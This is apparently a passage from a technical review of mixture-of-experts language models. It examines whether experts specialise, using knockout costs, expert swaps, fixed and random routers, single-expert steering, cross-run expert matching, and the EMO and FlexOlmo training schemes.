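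The paper treats the knockout cost as a measure of expert specialisation, but it also depends on how many tokens an expert receives. With balanced loads, each expert runs on a quarter of the tokens if there are 16 experts and on about 3% if there are 128. If removing an expert raised the loss by 0.04 on each token it received, the average increase over all tokens would be 0.01 with 16 experts and 0.00125 with 128. We would therefore expect the higher knockout cost with fewer experts even if all the experts were equally specialised.

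Average load can't explain why removing an expert does more damage when the training data is repeated more, but overfitting might. In a model with 64 experts, 32 repetitions raised the loss on C4 from 4.53 to 6.04 while the training loss fell. The predictions of such a model may be more sensitive to any disturbance, including the removal of any part. Dropout trains a model to cope with missing activations, so it is unsurprising that removing an expert does less damage when dropout is used.

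A large drop in performance when an expert is removed shows that the rest of the model, left as it is, doesn't make up for the expert's absence, but it doesn't show what the expert does. Removing an expert that closes brackets could reduce performance as much as removing one that adds the same vector to every token it receives. To tell them apart, one could measure the drop separately for different kinds of token, or replace the expert's output with its average instead of zero.

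Removing an expert can make a model's predictions much worse even when another expert could do the same job. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token and two of its experts are identical. Removing one could ruin the predictions for all the tokens it handled, although the other would process them in exactly the same way if the router sent them there.

In layers with a shared expert, the knockout cost can also fail the invariance test. In an earlier example, two routed experts multiplied the hidden state by 3 and 5. If each has a weight of one half, the layer outputs 4 times the hidden state, and removing the second expert reduces this to 1.5 times. In the equivalent version, the routed experts multiply by 1 and 3 and the shared expert by 2, so the same removal leaves 2.5 times the hidden state. Rescaling the remaining routed expert's weight to one removes the ambiguity, because both versions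 then output 3 times the hidden state.

### Comparing chosen experts with alternatives

In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) compared the experts that a router chose with others it could have chosen. Most of their comparisons concern the hidden states that experts receive, and therefore measure routing specialisation. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best capture the hidden states the router sends to it, which let them calculate how much of any hidden state those directions cover.

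They first measured how much the experts' directions overlap in three layers of each of six models. Their index divides the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the average distance between an expert's full set and the sets for small neighbourhoods of its own tokens. A value of 1 means that the directions differ about as much between experts as within a single expert. The median was 0.969, and values ranged from 0.776 to 1.060.

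The index could not have exceeded 1.2 in OLMoE or 1.4 in any of the models, because distances cannot exceed 1 and those within experts were already between 0.72 and 0.89. The distances between experts are therefore better evidence of overlap than the index, which Tian and colleagues argue would be well above 1 if directions were strictly divided between experts. In layer 4 of OLMoE, the distances between experts imply that two experts share about 30% of their directions on average, compared with about 6% for random sets.

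In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues put a layer's chosen experts in order of router score, although a real layer runs them in parallel. They then scored each expert by how much it covers of what the preceding experts leave uncovered.

Suppose the squared length of a hidden state is 100, with 50 along direction A, 30 along B, 4 along C, 2 along D and 14 elsewhere. The router's first choice covers A and B, which leaves 20 uncovered. Its second choice covers A and C. Since A is already covered, it adds only the 4 along C, or 20% of what was left. In an alternative pair, the first expert covers D and the second covers B. The table gives the result for each combination.

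| | After the router's first choice | After the alternative first expert |
|---|---|---|
| Router's second choice | 20% | 55% |
| Alternative second expert | 0% | 31% |

When both follow the same first expert, the router's second choice is better than the alternative in both columns. It looks worse when we compare the two pairs as they stand, at 20% against 31%, only because the alternative follows an expert that covered almost nothing.

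The same reversal occurred in real models. Tian and colleagues tested 39 combinations of layer and position in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. They compared each token's full set of chosen experts with control sets of other, about equally busy experts. The later choices covered a smaller share than the controls in all 39 cases. When they kept the preceding experts fixed and changed only the candidate, the router's choice covered a larger share in all 39, by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

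They then filled in all four cells of the two-by-two design, using the highest-scoring expert that the router had left out as the rival. The chosen expert again beat the rival in all 39 cases. Its advantage was always smaller after the actual preceding experts than after alternative ones, as in the example, where it is 20 points in the first column and 24 in the second. The router therefore seems to pick experts that each suit the token but don't complement each other especially well. The 39 cases come from only nine layers, so they are much weaker evidence than 39 independent cases would be.

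### Running a different expert

Two experts that cover the same directions aren't necessarily interchangeable, because they can compute different functions of the same input. Tian and colleagues therefore also changed which experts ran. Adding the chosen experts one at a time clearly lowered the loss in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and adding the eighth lowered it by 0.003. In DeepSeekMoE, where two shared experts ran throughout, only 4 of 15 additions clearly lowered the loss.

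In seven of nine layers, replacing the first-choice expert with another did more damage than replacing all the later choices together. In the other two layers, both in OLMoE, replacing the seven later choices did more damage.

The damage from a replacement is hard to interpret because it depends on the new expert's outputs for tokens it would not normally receive, and training never constrained those outputs. Two models with identical outputs could therefore suffer very different damage from the same swap. For example, an expert that has only ever received code would be expected to perform poorly on poetry.

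Swapping in the expert that narrowly missed selection is a fairer test, because that expert probably receives similar tokens at other times. Training briefly after the swap would show whether the replacement can learn the original expert's function.

### Fixed and random routers

A more drastic intervention is to train the whole model with a different router. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router in one layer with a fixed rule that assigned each token to one of 64 experts. The table compares several rules on Reddit comments.

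| How the layer assigns tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layer without experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Each vocabulary item to a random expert | 23.22 |
| Similar vocabulary items to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar vocabulary items to different experts | 23.17 |
| By the previous token | 24.16 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

Random assignment did better than the learned router, and assigning similar tokens to the same expert did worse than either. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens require the finest distinctions, so it helps to give them to different experts. Spreading out similar tokens probably also balanced the experts' loads, which could have contributed to the result.

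Some ways of dividing tokens among experts are clearly bad, since assigning them by position was no better than having no experts. But a low perplexity doesn't make a division natural. When Roller and colleagues assigned tokens by the next word in the text, perplexity fell to 1.97 because the choice of expert revealed most of the information about the word the model had to predict.

The success of random assignment is now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2021, a learned router did better than random assignment in a model with five sparse layers, scoring 23.00 against 23.21 (lower is better).

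*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five routing structures in models of about 80 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 1,024 experts with one hidden neuron each. The router placed tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and chose experts by cosine similarity. One structure chose 12 experts at once. Another chose four, updated the hidden state and chose again, for three rounds in total. The other three changed the number of rounds, the projection into the routing space or the scale of the output.

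| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Five cosine structures, three seeds each | 33.93–34.72 |
| No routing, ordinary layer with 12 neurons | 34.49 |
| Fixed random router | 35.03 |
| Fixed hash | 36.04 |

Every pair of cosine structures was equivalent within a margin of one perplexity point. The standard router did better, but it had five times as many routing parameters, and a cosine router of that size reached a perplexity of 33.14.

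The five structures may be equivalent partly because routing achieved little in any of them. Some did better and some did worse than an ordinary layer with 12 neurons, the number the sparse layer runs per token. Both fixed routers did worse than the ordinary layer, although Ternovtsii and Bilak take the modest losses from fixed routing as a sign that experts learn useful representations without a learned router.

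A fixed random router compares hidden states with fixed directions, so it still tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts rather than dividing tokens at random.

### Single experts and natural divisions

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak also intervened on single experts in these models. Moving a token's position in the routing space towards an expert for time words, such as "before" and "after", made such words more likely in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Rewriting the output vector of an expert for place names nearly halved the probability of those names on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

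Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% and place names by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert would rarely have been active. A better control would be to block another active expert.

Steering tokens towards an expert raised the probability of number words by 63%, but blocking an expert for number words changed almost nothing because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts. Steering tests what an expert can do when the router is made to favour it, while blocking tests how much the model relies on it. Steering is also not fully specific to the target expert, because moving a token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer. Each expert had only one neuron, so these results may not carry over to the much larger experts in commercial models.

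Removing a single expert can have a large effect even if many different divisions of the tokens among experts would work equally well. In the knockout example, the two experts are identical, so any division of the tokens between them is equally good, but removing one still ruins the output for the tokens it received.

If different divisions give the same loss, a low loss is no evidence that the division we observe reflects real structure in the text. Nor is it evidence against this, since a division by topic could follow a real distinction and still give no better predictions than an arbitrary one. It would be better evidence if separate training runs produced the same division when nothing forced them to.

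Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two runs with different seeds to look for experts with similar roles. They listed the 20 words that each expert's output favours most, then found the expert in the other run with the most similar list. The matched lists shared about five words on average. They describe this overlap as 500 times above random, but their baseline is the average overlap for one random pair of lists. The best match among 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, so the overlap is closer to five times chance.

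The weights of matched experts were no more similar than chance, as we would expect if the two runs' hidden states differ by a rotation. This seems to be the only published attempt to match individual experts between separately pretrained language models. It suggests that some roles partly recur across runs, at least for single-neuron experts.

### Roles fixed in advance

Developers can also constrain how experts divide the work during training. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model with 127 routed experts per layer in which all tokens in a document had to use experts from the same pool. The router picked each document's pool using its average probabilities over the document, so nobody had to define subjects. The method needed load balancing over many documents to train stably.

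The researchers then kept only the experts that the model used most for a given subject and tested it on questions about that subject. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for a standard model trained on the same data. Ten points is a large loss for a model that scores about 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The constraint slightly weakened the full EMO model, which solved 12.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9% for the standard model. The results are good evidence that groups of experts in EMO have distinct functions, but they don't show what any single expert contributes.

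*FlexOlmo* assigns a role to each expert. The full version trains seven experts separately, on data such as news, computer code and mathematics, each alongside the same frozen public expert. It trains each expert's router vector together with that expert and keeps the public expert's router vector frozen. Stacking these vectors gives the complete router. Text from a given domain tends to activate the matching expert, although the public expert also runs often. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

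The news data affected only the news expert and its router vector, so deleting both removes that data's influence. Removing an expert from a jointly trained model can't guarantee this, because the same text also shaped the attention layers and the other experts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends separate training to later stages such as reinforcement learning and lets developers replace one expert without retraining the others.

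Knowing an expert's training data isn't enough to know what it does. In *FlexOlmo*'s tests, further training on mathematics alone raised the public model's code score from 1.1 to 15.8, while training on code raised it to 21.0. Training on news raised the model's news-writing score only slightly, from 76.0 to 77.7.

Some of these choices resemble the constraints that statisticians use to identify a model. Freezing the public router vector works like choosing a baseline bloc in the election model, because training can't shift all the router vectors by the same amount if one of them is fixed. Assigning a dataset to each expert also settles which expert is which, as sorting the groups does in a Bayesian analysis.

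However, choosing a baseline leaves a model's predictions unchanged, whereas assigning data to experts changes which model training produces. Assigning data is closer to Gormley and Murphy's decision to keep covariates out of the experts, which made the blocs easier to describe but might have made the model fit worse. A version of *FlexOlmo* with four experts had an average test score of 47.8. A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 with about twice the computing power, but 46.3 with the same computing power as *FlexOlmo* and half the data.
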